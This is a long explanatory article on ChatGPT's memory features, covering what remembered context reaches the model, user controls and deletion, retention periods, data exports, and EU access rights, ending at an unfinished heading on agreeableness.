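OpenAI's announcement and help page do not specify the form in which the memory state is stored. Press reports described only the memory summary, an editable page in settings that shows users a high-level view. The Decoder described a coherent prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. NDTV's *ChatGPT Is 'Dreaming' To Cure Its Digital Amnesia* described a bulleted breakdown of all of ChatGPT's information about the user. The stored version could be prose, a list of dated facts, or separate records that the software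 assembles when needed. OpenAI's sample memories are ordinary sentences, but one addresses the user as "you" and another calls her "the user", so they are probably illustrations rather than stored text.

The summary doesn't show everything, contrary to NDTV's description. OpenAI states that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the page, or drawn from sources that OpenAI doesn't display individually. The model may therefore read information that the user can't find there, and some prompts may not include every detail in the summary. Users can mark a detail "Don't mention this again", but OpenAI notes that this doesn't delete the original source. OpenAI doesn't explain whether software removes the detail before the model reads the prompt or the model reads it along with an instruction not to mention it.

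There is no published figure for how much text V3 adds to a prompt. Khemani's profile under the earlier system was almost 4,000 tokens long. The larger memory capacity for Plus and Pro users might have made the injected text longer, or it might have let OpenAI store more and select what to inject.

OpenAI has also not said when dreaming runs. According to NDTV, ChatGPT reviews transcripts "during low-traffic periods" after the user closes a chat. That would be a sensible way to use idle computers, but OpenAI did not mention it in its announcement. OpenAI does warn that memory updates can take time to spread through its systems, and it allows a few hours for a change in how a project uses memory to take effect. This suggests that some of the text is prepared in advance, though the delay could also come from ordinary copying between servers.

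The extracted prompts from 2025 can't fill these gaps because they predate V3. Even an extract from the current system would be provisional evidence. It could show what text the model received in one chat on one account, but not how the software stored that information or what it left out.

A user can still learn something about the timing from her own account. 爱范儿 reports that the memory summary shows when it was last updated. She can mention an invented hobby in an ordinary chat, note when it appears in the summary, and ask about her hobbies in a new chat each day until then. If ChatGPT names the hobby before it appears in the summary, and doesn't list the original chat as a source, the model probably had access to remembered text that the summary did not show. This would not be proof, because OpenAI warns that the list of sources can be incomplete.

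## What can users see, correct and delete?

Users can view and change most of what ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers, but OpenAI's help pages describe no way to read the injected text as the model receives it. Users can only influence that text indirectly, by editing notes, deleting chats or files, and turning settings off. The table lists the controls that OpenAI described in autumn 2026, though some accounts don't have all of them. "Not documented" means that OpenAI's pages describe no such control.

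| Injected context | View | Edit | Delete | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Yes, in settings | Yes | Yes | For one chat, with an unpersonalised temporary chat |
| Saved memories | Yes, as a list | Yes | Yes, singly or all at once | Yes |
| Chat-history profile | Partly, in the memory summary | Yes, by correcting the summary | Yes, from the summary or by switching it off | Yes |
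| Recent chats | The chats, but not the text taken from them | Not documented | Yes, by deleting the chats | Yes, with the same setting as the profile |
| Usage metadata | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Files and connected apps | Yes, in Library or the app | In the original app | Yes, in Library or the app | Disconnect the app, or turn memory off |

OpenAI documents only one item of the usage metadata found in the prompts extracted in 2025, the account name. It says ChatGPT may use the name when Reference chat history is on. Turning the setting off may therefore remove the name from the prompt, and perhaps the rest of the metadata, but OpenAI doesn't promise either.

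### The memory summary

On the memory summary page, a user can type a correction into a text field, or highlight a passage and correct that. If the summary describes her as vegetarian and she now eats fish, she can change it there without waiting for it to come up in a later chat. OpenAI says in its launch post that she can also give instructions on which topics ChatGPT should bring up, and when.

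The option to delete seems to have come eight days after the launch. Tech Dev Notes' *Memory summary controls added* (2026), an entry in a third-party log of app changes, dates it to 12 June. According to that entry, users could now delete individual memories or choose "Delete and turn off memory" from a menu. On its current help page, OpenAI advises users to delete unwanted items from the summary but does not list a button for deleting a single item among the summary page's controls.

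OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details, so users can't conclude that ChatGPT has no record of a fact just because the summary doesn't mention it. The omissions also make "Delete and turn off memory" ambiguous. OpenAI says this option deletes the remembered information "shown in the summary", but it is unclear what happens to information the summary left out. With memory off, ChatGPT should no longer use that information for personalisation, though it may still be stored.

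For more detail, OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers. But the model generates its answer, so it can omit or invent items, as it did when people extracted its prompts in 2025.

### Sources

Users can check why they got a particular answer by looking at Sources, a list that may appear below a reply. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 for all consumer plans on the web. The list can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. Depending on the item, users can open it, correct it, delete it, or mark it as relevant or not relevant.

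Suppose the vegetarian has gone back to eating meat, asks for a dinner menu and gets six meatless dishes. If Sources lists the saved memory about her diet, she can correct it immediately. If it lists a chat from March, she doesn't have to search through hundreds of conversations to find one of the conversations where she mentioned her diet.

OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor behind an answer. For example, it may list only some of the most relevant past chats, not all those that ChatGPT searched and used. If she deletes the one chat listed, ChatGPT could still produce the same menu tomorrow from an unlisted chat. A listed source is good evidence that ChatGPT drew on that item, but ChatGPT may have used saved information even when the list is empty.

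### More visible than in 2025, but less exact

In May 2025, when users had no page for viewing the chat-history profile, Rehberger argued on Embrace The Red that they should at least be able to delete entries they disagreed with. He also suspected that OpenAI had not released the feature in Europe because the GDPR would require it to let people export this information. Khemani had no page where he could correct his profile's false entry about a trip to Turkey. He could now correct it if the trip appeared in the summary.

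By that comparison, users can now see more. But the summary is less exact than the list of saved memories. Each entry on the list was a separate note, so a user who deleted one knew what she had removed. The summary describes stored information that she can't see, so she doesn't know which of the summary's words reach the model or how her correction changes the stored information.

A user on OpenAI's developer forum calls the change "really disruptive" in a thread titled *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*. They had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer", and the explicit list was a major reason they had stayed with ChatGPT instead of moving to a competitor such as Claude. Custom instructions can serve some of the same purpose, and OpenAI raised their length limit for most paying users in July 2026.

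The change probably helps more people than it hurts. In Dash and colleagues' audit, most people with saved memories had never visibly asked for one, so they are likely to find a readable overview more useful than a list they never maintained.

People who want the list can choose "Saved memories" in the memory settings, if their account has that option, and switch back to the newer version later with "Try improved memory". Depending on the plan and platform, the older version also has search, sorting and a version history. Switching doesn't delete any chats. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to the information behind the summary while the older list is on.

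### Removing one fact

If the former vegetarian deletes the chat from March to make ChatGPT forget her old diet, the saved memory "User is vegetarian" remains, and the model can still read it the next time she asks for a recipe.

If a user deletes only the saved memory about her diet, the chat it came from remains in her history. With chat-history referencing on, ChatGPT can get this information from that chat again. The fact may reappear in different words, and she might think the deletion failed.

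"Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the chat or the memory. OpenAI says it "reduces future references" to the information, but doesn't promise to stop them. The wording also covers only what ChatGPT mentions, so ChatGPT might stop calling her a vegetarian but still leave chicken out of its suggestions.

OpenAI advises users who want to remove a fact completely to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, other regular and archived chats, Library files and connected apps. This is manageable for something mentioned once, such as a medical test, but much harder for a diet, which may have come up in every recipe request over two years. Correcting the summary is then more practical than trying to erase every mention.

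OpenAI doesn't say whether deleting a chat also removes what dreaming has already derived from it. It does promise something similar for projects, the folders in which users keep related chats and files. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* says that when a user limits a project's memory to that project, information from it "is removed from memory used outside the project". So the software must be able either to trace remembered information to its source chats or to rebuild the memory without them. It could presumably do the same after a user deletes a single chat, but the advice to check the summary separately suggests that users shouldn't rely on that.

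Some other actions can be mistaken for deletion. Archiving a chat keeps it in the account. Locking a chat, an option since October 2026, hides it behind a PIN but does not remove what ChatGPT had already remembered from it. OpenAI notes that turning off "Improve the model for everyone" also leaves saved chats in place.

When users change their custom instructions, earlier versions can remain in their chat history, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*. To remove them, users have to delete the conversations in which those versions applied.

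### What the 30-day periods cover

OpenAI mentions a 30-day period in several places. In some, it is the deadline for deleting something, and in others, it is how long OpenAI may keep a copy.

| What the user does | What the 30 days cover | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | OpenAI deletes it from its systems within 30 days | Saved memories from the chat, and files saved separately |
| Deletes a saved memory | OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | The chat it came from |
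| Turns off Reference chat history | OpenAI deletes what ChatGPT remembered from past chats within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Has a temporary chat and doesn't save it | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days | Nothing in the chat history |
| Deletes a project | OpenAI deletes its chats, instructions and files within 30 days | Files saved separately in Library |
| Deletes the account | OpenAI deletes its custom instructions within 30 days | Possibly chat records no longer linked to the user |

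A deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once, and neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a chat past the deletion deadline if it has a security or legal obligation to do so, or if it has already removed the identifying details and the link to the account.

These periods cover only storage, and a fact can stop influencing answers well before OpenAI erases it. Once a user deletes a saved memory, ChatGPT no longer uses it for personalisation, but OpenAI keeps the log for safety and debugging. For the chat-history profile, OpenAI gives a deadline for deletion but doesn't say when ChatGPT stops using the information. Changes to memory also take time to spread, so if ChatGPT suggests a vegetarian menu the day after a user deletes a memory about being vegetarian, the deletion may still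 have worked.

Deletion can also fail temporarily. OpenAI's *ChatGPT users on web are unable to delete conversations* (2025) records a fault on 26 November 2025 that took at least four hours to fix.

### The memories that went missing in November 2025

Earlier that month, some users lost memories they had not deleted. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), a third-party copy of OpenAI's status notices, dates the first notice to 6 November. OpenAI first said only that it was investigating missing memories. It then reported a partial recovery for some affected users and warned that those who had created new memories during the incident might still see gaps. After finding the cause and rolling out a fix, it said all affected services had "fully recovered".

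In its notices, OpenAI doesn't name the cause or say how many people were affected. Restoring the service doesn't necessarily restore every note, and the final notice doesn't mention the gaps.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* recommends logging out and back in, which some users reported fixed the problem. If that doesn't work, a user with a backup has to restore each memory by typing "Remember that..." followed by the detail, because there is no bulk import. The model writes the new note, so its wording may differ from the old one.

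### How the settings depend on each other

Accounts with the older settings have two switches, Reference saved memories and Reference chat history. Turning off the first also turns off the second, but users can turn off chat history alone. Other accounts have a single Memory switch.

On its page about the two older settings, OpenAI says that turning off saved memory doesn't delete anything ChatGPT has already remembered. But this also turns off Reference chat history, which presumably starts the 30-day deletion of the information derived from past chats. If a user turns both settings back on two months later, her saved memories should be unchanged, but ChatGPT will have to build a new profile from the chats still in her history.

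If a user turns off the single Memory switch by choosing "Delete and turn off memory" but keeps her chats, ChatGPT may build a new profile containing the same facts when she turns memory back on.

Parents can also manage some memory controls on a linked teenager's account, and an organisation can restrict memory for its staff. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI leaves the improved memory off by default and tells customers not to enter patients' health information while using it, because their health-privacy agreement with the company doesn't cover the feature.

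### Temporary chats

A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history and doesn't create or update memories. In May 2026, OpenAI described temporary chats as neither using nor updating memory. Since 27 August, users have been able to choose between a personalised temporary chat, which can use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins (connections to other apps and services), and an unpersonalised one, which uses none of these. They have to choose before sending their first message and can't switch during the conversation.

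It is unclear whether temporary chats are personalised by default. OpenAI's August release note said they were not personalised unless the user chose otherwise, but its page about projects says that personalisation is on by default and that ChatGPT saves the user's choice. OpenAI may have changed the default since August. Users who want an answer that doesn't draw on memory may want to check the label before typing, especially if they started using temporary chats when these always ignored memory.

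Users can also now save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular one. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, this applies even to chats that began without personalisation. If memory is on, ChatGPT can then use the chat to personalise later answers. For example, if someone asks about an illness in a temporary chat and saves the chat to keep one useful paragraph, the whole conversation becomes available to memory.

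### Keeping one project separate

Temporary chats are inconvenient for work that lasts several weeks, because each one starts without the context of the last. Project-only memory, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025, is meant for such work. With this setting, ChatGPT can use other chats in the same project but not saved memories or chats outside it, and it can't use the project's chats elsewhere. Willison welcomed the setting as the control he had asked for in May over which old conversations ChatGPT took into account.

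By default on most plans, ChatGPT can use outside chats when answering in a project and project chats when answering outside it, although it gives priority to the project's own material. On Enterprise and Edu plans, the default keeps a project's chats separate from other conversations, but ChatGPT can still use the member's saved memories in them.

Since 14 August 2026, users have been able to change the memory setting on an existing project. They can't change it on a shared project, where memory is always project-only. Otherwise, a colleague's question could bring up something from another member's private chats. The restriction remains even if the owner later removes all the other members.

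Project-only memory keeps a project's context separate from other chats, but OpenAI confirms that users can't see a list of what ChatGPT remembers within a project. To stop ChatGPT from using a particular conversation, they have to delete that chat or, where the settings allow it, move it out of the project.

On non-Enterprise accounts with the two older switches, project-only memory works only if both are on. Someone who turned memory off to keep her conversations from mixing would have to turn it back on everywhere to get a project that keeps them separate.

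### Safety notes that remain when memory is off

Turning off memory does not stop ChatGPT from using earlier conversations for safety. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, which currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI states that such limited context may also inform replies in temporary chats, whether or not those chats are personalised.

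This exception can help when someone mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat, then opens another and asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The second question looks routine on its own, but with a note from the first chat, the model can answer more carefully and direct the person to help. Someone in that state is unlikely to turn memory on first to give ChatGPT that context.

OpenAI reports that its safety updates improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses across several conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These figures come from the company's own tests on difficult scenarios. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still responded badly.

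The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factuality. If a note wrongly described a novelist's research on poisons as a plan to use them, she would have no documented way to read, correct or delete it. OpenAI says it keeps the notes "only for a limited time", but doesn't say how long that is or whether deleting the original chat removes them sooner.

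OpenAI distinguishes safety summaries from personalisation and long-term memory, which is fair given their narrow purpose. But the summaries still contain information from past chats that the software can give the model in a new one. OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, where ordinary students and professionals ask many questions that could look dangerous out of context.

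## What does an exported conversation leave out?

The settings pages show what ChatGPT remembers about a user today. The data export is the closest thing OpenAI offers to a record of what the model read when it answered an earlier question. It contains the user's messages, ChatGPT's replies and, often, the moment when ChatGPT saved a note about the user. But published descriptions of the format don't mention any record of the notes that the model read in later chats.

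### Two ways to get a copy

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes two ways to export data. The first is a button under Data Controls in settings, which is available to Free, Plus and Pro accounts and eligible university and school (Edu) workspaces, but not to members of Business and Enterprise workspaces. OpenAI may take up to seven days to prepare the archive, and the download link expires 24 hours after it arrives. OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* adds that members can export only their own data.

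The second route is the Privacy Portal, a separate website where people can request their data or exercise other privacy rights. It is also the route for anyone who can't sign in to ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't say whether the portal's copy contains anything that the other copy lacks. In *Data export not visible and privacy.chatgpt.com keeps cancelling my DL reqs*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, F0rkster reports that the export button had disappeared from settings and that three portal requests in a row were cancelled.

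On its general export page, OpenAI describes the contents of the ZIP file only as "your chat history and other relevant account data". For Edu workspaces, it says the archive can include conversation files, the files and other assets used in chats, and metadata about the account and its conversations. People who have opened their own archives give more detail. The table combines lists from *ChatGPT Export Format*, part of the documentation for a program that converts exports into readable files, and Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, which maps the export onto a common format for data from AI assistants.

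| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| conversations.json, or several numbered files | The saved chats, including messages the app hides |
| chat.html | The same chats, for reading in a browser |
| user.json | Account ID, email address, phone number, plan |
| user_settings.json | Feature switches, such as whether OpenAI may train on the chats |
| message_feedback.json | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
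| shared_conversations.json | Chats the user has shared by link |
| tool_messages.json | Responses from tools, on the Portable AI Memory list only |
| Images and other files | Uploads and generated pictures |

Neither list includes a file of memories. The second list is stronger evidence that exports lacked one, because the Portable AI Memory project had good reason to include such a file if it found one. However, both lists predate the memory system of June 2026, and OpenAI changes the archive without much notice. For example, older archives had conversations.json at the top level, but current ones keep it in a subfolder, according to instructions from Epoch AI, a research organisation with an online tool for analysing exports.

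Asking ChatGPT about the export format can't replace opening the file. In *ChatGPT Export Data organization has changed ... again, with no documentation*, a forum user reports asking GPT-4o with web search turned on, which didn't help because there was no documentation online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, worked out the changes in conversations.json for the same user.

### A conversation stored as a tree

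The export stores a chat as a tree, although the screen shows it as a list. *Data Models*, from the same converter's documentation, describes the structure. Each conversation has a "mapping", a collection of nodes. A node contains its own ID, its parent's ID, its children's IDs and usually one message. The tree begins with an empty node, and a field named "current_node" points to the end of the branch last in use.

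Branches appear when a user edits an earlier message. Suppose the vegetarian asks what to cook for six guests, then changes "six" to "eight" and sends the question again. The file contains both versions as children of the same parent. When answering the second version, the model received only the messages on that branch, not the first version. To recover the chat as it stood at the end, a program starts at current_node and follows the parents back to the root. Someone who read the file from top to bottom would wrongly conclude that the model had received both questions.

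Four other fields help to identify a message:

- The author's role is user, assistant, tool or system.
- The recipient is the person or tool the message was meant for, which distinguishes a call to bio from a reply to the user.
- The weight is 1 for a visible message and 0 for a hidden one.
- The content type indicates what kind of material it is, such as ordinary text, code, an image or a web page that ChatGPT read.

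By default, the converter leaves out messages with a weight of 0, so someone who reads only the converted chats may miss text that is in the JSON file.

Custom instructions have their own content type, "user_editable_context". The stored record may include OpenAI's wording as well as the user's. The blog post *ChatGPT's personal memory affects everything in responses* reproduces a field named "user_profile" that opens with much the same wording as the July 2023 extraction. The field name and quotation marks look like stored data rather than a model's reply, but the format alone doesn't establish that the text came from an export.

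### How a memory write appears

When the vegetarian asked ChatGPT in March to remember her diet, the model sent a note to bio and the tool confirmed it. In the export, those two steps would look roughly like this. The example is constructed, with shortened IDs and most fields removed:

```json
{
  "n2": {
    "parent": "n1",
    "children": ["n3"],
    "message": {
      "author": {"role": "assistant"},
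      "recipient": "bio",
      "content": {
        "content_type": "text",
        "parts": ["User is vegetarian."]
      }
    }
  },
  "n3": {
    "parent": "n2",
    "children": ["n4"],
    "message": {
      "author": {"role": "tool", "name": "bio"},
      "content": {
        "content_type": "text",
        "parts": ["Model set context updated."]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Node n1, which is not shown, would contain her request, and n4 would contain the visible answer. The layout follows a real tool message that a forum user posted in *Questions about the JSON structures in the exported conversations.json*. That message came from the image generator, but its author, content, parent and children are arranged in the same way.

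Users have used these records to recover lost memories. In another forum thread, *Memory all deleted and wiped clean with 4o launch*, one person recommends opening chat.html, searching for "Model set context updated", copying each note into a document, then uploading the document and asking ChatGPT to save everything. The person warns that the result is "only an approximation" and that ChatGPT may need several reminders to add what it missed.

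The export is also an approximate record of the saved memories. It contains the message that the model sent to bio, but OpenAI's software may have merged that message with an older note or stored it in a different form. A message beginning "Forget" goes to the same tool, so a search for the confirmation phrase can find deletions as well as additions. No conversation records the deletions a user makes in settings, because they happen outside any chat.

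These gaps can mislead a reader about which notes the model read. If the user deleted the note about her diet in May, the March chat still shows it being saved, and someone studying the export might think the model read it in June. If she deleted the March chat but kept the note, the model would still read "User is vegetarian" in June, but the export would not show where the note came from.

### The same dinner question, as read and as exported

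ChatGPT saves a note in one chat but can read it in every later chat, because the software puts the note into each new prompt. OpenAI's records of the save don't show how many later prompts included the note or which answers it affected.

Suppose the user asks in June, "What should I cook for six guests on Saturday?" ChatGPT suggests a mushroom lasagne that takes under an hour and contains no nuts. She had not mentioned any of these requirements in that chat. The table compares some of the text the prompt could have contained with what she would expect to find in the export, based on the published descriptions.

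| Text that could have affected the answer | What the export contains |
|---|---|
| Her question | The full text, in the June chat |
| Her custom instructions | A user_editable_context record |
| A saved memory that she is vegetarian | The write in the March chat, but no documented record in June |
| A profile note that she prefers quick recipes | No documented record |
| Her message last week about a guest's nut allergy | The original message in last week's chat, without a link to June |
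| Her local time, device and other usage data | A few related details, such as the time of the message and the model |
| OpenAI's instructions and tool descriptions | Hidden system messages, which may not contain the full text |

Someone reading only the June chat would find an ordinary question followed by an oddly specific menu. With the whole archive, she could search for "vegetarian" and "nuts" and make a good guess about the reasons. But the search would return the same results even if neither note had been in the prompt and the model had picked a popular dish. The archive can show that ChatGPT had a chance to learn a fact, but not that the fact was in the June prompt.

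Some reads probably do leave traces in the export. The converter's documentation lists a content type for the reasoning of some models, which might include a line about the user's diet. If ChatGPT looks up an old chat by calling a tool, as Khemani and Blaho describe, the export may also include the call and its result, as it does for a web search, though OpenAI doesn't document this. The export is therefore most likely to leave out text that the software inserts before the model starts work, such as saved memories and the chat-history profile.

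This limit also affects how to read the academic audits. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* opens with OpenAI's description of dreaming and attributes its findings to "background memory synthesis". Its data, however, are notes that ChatGPT wrote with the bio tool during conversations. They come from exports that participants donated in February 2026, four months before the new version of dreaming. The results may well be right about saved memories, but they can't establish how the background process condenses people's health information, because these records don't contain its output.

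### How strong is the evidence for the gap?

The best evidence that exports lack injected memories is that several independent descriptions of them mention no such record. *Data Models* lists twelve content types, including one for custom instructions (`user_editable_context`) but none for saved memories or a profile. Portable AI Memory doesn't map a type for memories either.

Lists like these are incomplete, though. *ChatGPTからエクスポートしたconversations.json*, a page of unfinished Japanese notes from 2024 about the export, lists seven content types but omits custom instructions. Its author may have had none set, or may have used an export from before OpenAI stored them as a content type. A type for memories could be missing from *Data Models* for a similar reason. The converter also accepts types it doesn't recognise, so it would process an unfamiliar memory record without an error that might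 alert its developer.

Researchers who worked with large numbers of exports also seem to have had no better source. Karnam and colleagues report that their 300 participants received a profile, conversations, shared conversations, feedback and other files such as PDFs and images. Dash and colleagues, who used part of that collection to study memory, found memory entries through the confirmations from bio. If every later chat had contained a filled-in list of memories, they could have examined ChatGPT's portrait of each user more directly, by studying the list the model received and how it changed over time. Garimella also describes extracting memories from people's histories and doesn't mention a list of those currently in use.

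None of this proves that OpenAI never exports the injected text. A type for it could exist and be empty, appear only in some accounts, or have arrived with a later version of the archive. A user can check her own account with an invented fact:

1. In one chat, she asks ChatGPT to remember that her bicycle is called Ottoline Brack, and confirms in settings that it has saved the note.
2. With chat-history referencing turned off, she opens a new chat and asks for the name of her bicycle, without typing it.
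3. If ChatGPT answers correctly, she requests an export and searches the JSON files for "Ottoline".

The name should appear in the first chat, where she typed it, and in ChatGPT's answer in the second. If it also appears in a hidden message before that answer, the export contains at least some of the memory text given to the model. If it doesn't, she has a clear example of ChatGPT using remembered text that the export leaves out. She should also search for "model_editable_context" and look for any unfamiliar content type. The result would hold only for her account and that version of the export, but it would be better evidence than a list of content types compiled months earlier.

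### Shared links contain even less

People usually show others a strange answer from ChatGPT by sharing a link to a copy of that one conversation. Readers can't see the sender's saved memories, profile or other chats, so they can rarely tell from the link alone why ChatGPT gave an answer that depended on them.

The Sources list could help, but a reader shouldn't infer much from its absence. A shared link might reasonably omit the list because it could reveal the titles of private chats to strangers. OpenAI also warns that Sources can be incomplete even in the user's own account, so an answer shared without sources could still be heavily personalised.

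According to OpenAI's *Data Export*, the file on shared links contains each link's ID, the conversation's ID and title, and whether the user shared it anonymously. The user can find the original chat elsewhere in the archive by its conversation ID, but OpenAI doesn't mention any record of the memories behind the shared answer.

### Does the law require more?

People in the EU may be entitled to more than the ordinary export. Article 15 of the GDPR gives them the right to learn whether a company is processing their personal data and to get a copy of it. The company must also explain, among other things, why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it plans to keep it and, if the data came from somewhere else, what it knows about the source. The company normally has one month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests.

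These rights also cover personal data that the person didn't type. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person. A profile note such as "User prefers quick vegetarian recipes" is an assessment of a named account holder, so it should count too, even if it is wrong.

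In a later case, decided in 2023 and involving the Austrian credit agency CRIF, the court held that a person must receive a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. A general description may not be enough. On that reading, the memory summary alone would not fully answer an access request, because OpenAI acknowledges that it can omit details. Neither case was about a chatbot, and a company can limit a copy to protect other people's rights, which could matter for notes about a user's spouse or children.

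The right to data portability, in Article 20, is narrower. It gives people a machine-readable copy of data they have provided, so that they can take it to another service. A user's messages fit that description much better than notes ChatGPT has inferred from them, so a user who wants to see her profile would do better to rely on the right of access.

On Embrace The Red, Rehberger suggested that the GDPR delayed chat-history referencing in Europe because users couldn't inspect the profile. This is speculation, and he qualified it with "if I'm not mistaken". His legal point is reasonable, but OpenAI had also held back saved memories from Europe in April 2024, even though users could read and delete those in settings. A lack of visibility therefore can't explain both delays, though it may have contributed to the one for chat-history referencing.

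The academic datasets don't establish what OpenAI would send to a European who used her Article 15 right to ask specifically for her profile. Karnam and colleagues describe their participants as using that right, but about half of them lived in the United States, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) applies to people in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The files the participants received also closely match the ordinary export, so most of them probably used the same download that OpenAI offers everyone.

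Such a request, made through the Privacy Portal, would need to ask specifically for the information ChatGPT has derived from the user's past chats, any text that OpenAI stores for use in her future prompts, and any safety summaries about her. If the reply contained only the usual ZIP file, she could ask OpenAI to confirm whether it holds anything else, and complain to her national data-protection authority if she found the answer inadequate. The right of access covers data that a company still holds, so a request in October could return her current profile but not a prompt that OpenAI assembled in June and didn't keep.

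### Rebuilding an old prompt

A user can reconstruct the visible part of a conversation quite well from the export. She can follow the parent links to recover which messages were on the branch at each point and when they were sent. The file also includes the model's name, such as "gpt-4o", although OpenAI has updated models without changing their public names. Web pages that ChatGPT read may be there in full.

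The reconstruction is less certain for a long chat. The export preserves the whole branch, but if the branch was too long for the context window, the software must have cut or condensed something. Missing attachments can also make it less certain. In *Data Export does NOT export images and other files anymore?*, users report archives without the images they expected, and one found them in a second export, which also failed at first. If a question was about a photograph of a fridge, the text alone won't show which ingredients the model could see.

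Saved memories take more work to reconstruct. Starting from the earliest chat, the user could apply the changes from each message sent to the bio tool, in order, and stop just before the June question. This would give her a plausible list, but it would not reflect notes from chats she had deleted or changes she had made in settings. She would also have to assume that the software included every note in the prompt, which has been doubtful since OpenAI began ranking memories in October 2025. For accounts on the newer memory system, the list would also lack anything dreaming wrote in the background.

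The documented export doesn't let her do the same for the profile. She could ask ChatGPT to repeat its current notes, or read the memory summary herself, but both show only the current profile. The June version may have been different, and any correction she has made since then would make the comparison less reliable.

How much an export leaves out depends on the chat. Her question about six guests is about 12 tokens long. If her profile was as long as Khemani's, at almost 4,000 tokens, the question would be about 0.3% of the combined text. In a long discussion of a document she had pasted in, the profile would be a small part of the model's input, and the export would be much closer to complete.

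The export also can't restore the information ChatGPT had saved about the user. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that a user can upload old conversations to a new account as reference material. This doesn't transfer her memories or custom instructions. The model can read the uploaded file in that one chat and may find the old dinner question there, but the upload doesn't bring back the notes that helped it answer.

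### What a complete record would store

The simplest complete record would be an exact copy of everything the model read before each reply, in order. It would include the hidden instructions, the injected context and the results of any tools. To interpret that copy later, an investigator would also need:

- the precise version of the model and its settings;
- the ID and version of each memory in the prompt, with a link to the chats or files behind it;
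- a record of any searches through old chats, including what they returned;
- the text that the software removed or shortened to make the prompt fit.

This would show whether the note about nuts was in the June prompt, which the current export can't do. If it was, the investigator could remove it and see whether the answers changed. That would mean running the prompt many times, because models usually choose among likely words at random and the same prompt can produce different answers.

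Size is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A 4,000-token profile takes up roughly 18 kilobytes as plain text. Karnam and colleagues' participants had about 460 conversations each, so saving a copy with every conversation would add around eight megabytes. *ChatGPT Export Format* gives 10 to 100 megabytes as a common export size for accounts with 50 to 500 conversations. Since the profile doesn't change with every chat, OpenAI could save space by storing each version once and linking to it.

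Privacy is a more serious difficulty. If the user deleted a note about an illness, hundreds of old prompts could still contain it, and anyone who obtained her archive would find it attached to conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. Storing versions separately would help here too, because OpenAI could erase the text of a deleted note everywhere at once and leave a marker in its place. The user could no longer reconstruct that answer exactly, but she would still know that the model had received more than her question.

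## What goes wrong when unseen context shapes an answer?

Two people can send the same message to the same ChatGPT model and get different answers because the software adds different text to each prompt. In his spring 2025 post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger noted that one user might not be able to reproduce what another saw. He also suspected that some of the odd ChatGPT behaviour people post on social media comes from the poster's profile or recent chats.

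For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through their APIs, which add no information about the user. When a prompt asked for five companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers but only 35% of the answers from users' accounts.

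Memory isn't the only possible cause of the gap. The apps also add their own instructions and data such as the user's location, and some participants asked their questions in chats that already contained messages. Half of the people who started the survey didn't finish it. Still, the comparison shows that tests of a bare model can be a poor guide to what people get from the app.

### A sign nobody asked for

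In spring 2025, Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large blue sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he was based. When he asked why, ChatGPT said that the sign suited the photo's setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the profile he later extracted contained notes about the town and his fondness for pelicans. ChatGPT removed the sign when he asked it to.

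Dealing with the sign took Willison one extra message, but the same information also spoiled his test of how well o3 could work out where a photo was taken. He had used an ambiguous picture of his neighbourhood, then realised that ChatGPT could tell where he was from his earlier chats. A correct guess was no longer evidence that the model had worked out the location from the picture, so he ran the whole test again.

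He objects that using a language model well means controlling what it reads. Saved memories had left him in control because he could browse the notes and delete unhelpful ones. The chat-history profile had no such list, and he didn't want his sillier conversations to affect prompts for serious work. The only remedies he found were archiving a silly chat or turning the whole feature off.

The usual reply is that personalisation saves repetition and that anyone who dislikes it can switch it off. Willison concedes that information from old chats is "clearly useful in some situations". He also found his extracted profile better edited than he had feared. He was reluctant to turn the feature off because he wanted to see what ordinary users see.

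The off switch is a good solution for Willison, who recognised the sign, but it helps less when a user doesn't notice that an old chat has affected her answer, because she has no reason to look for the setting.

### Does memory make a model too agreeable?

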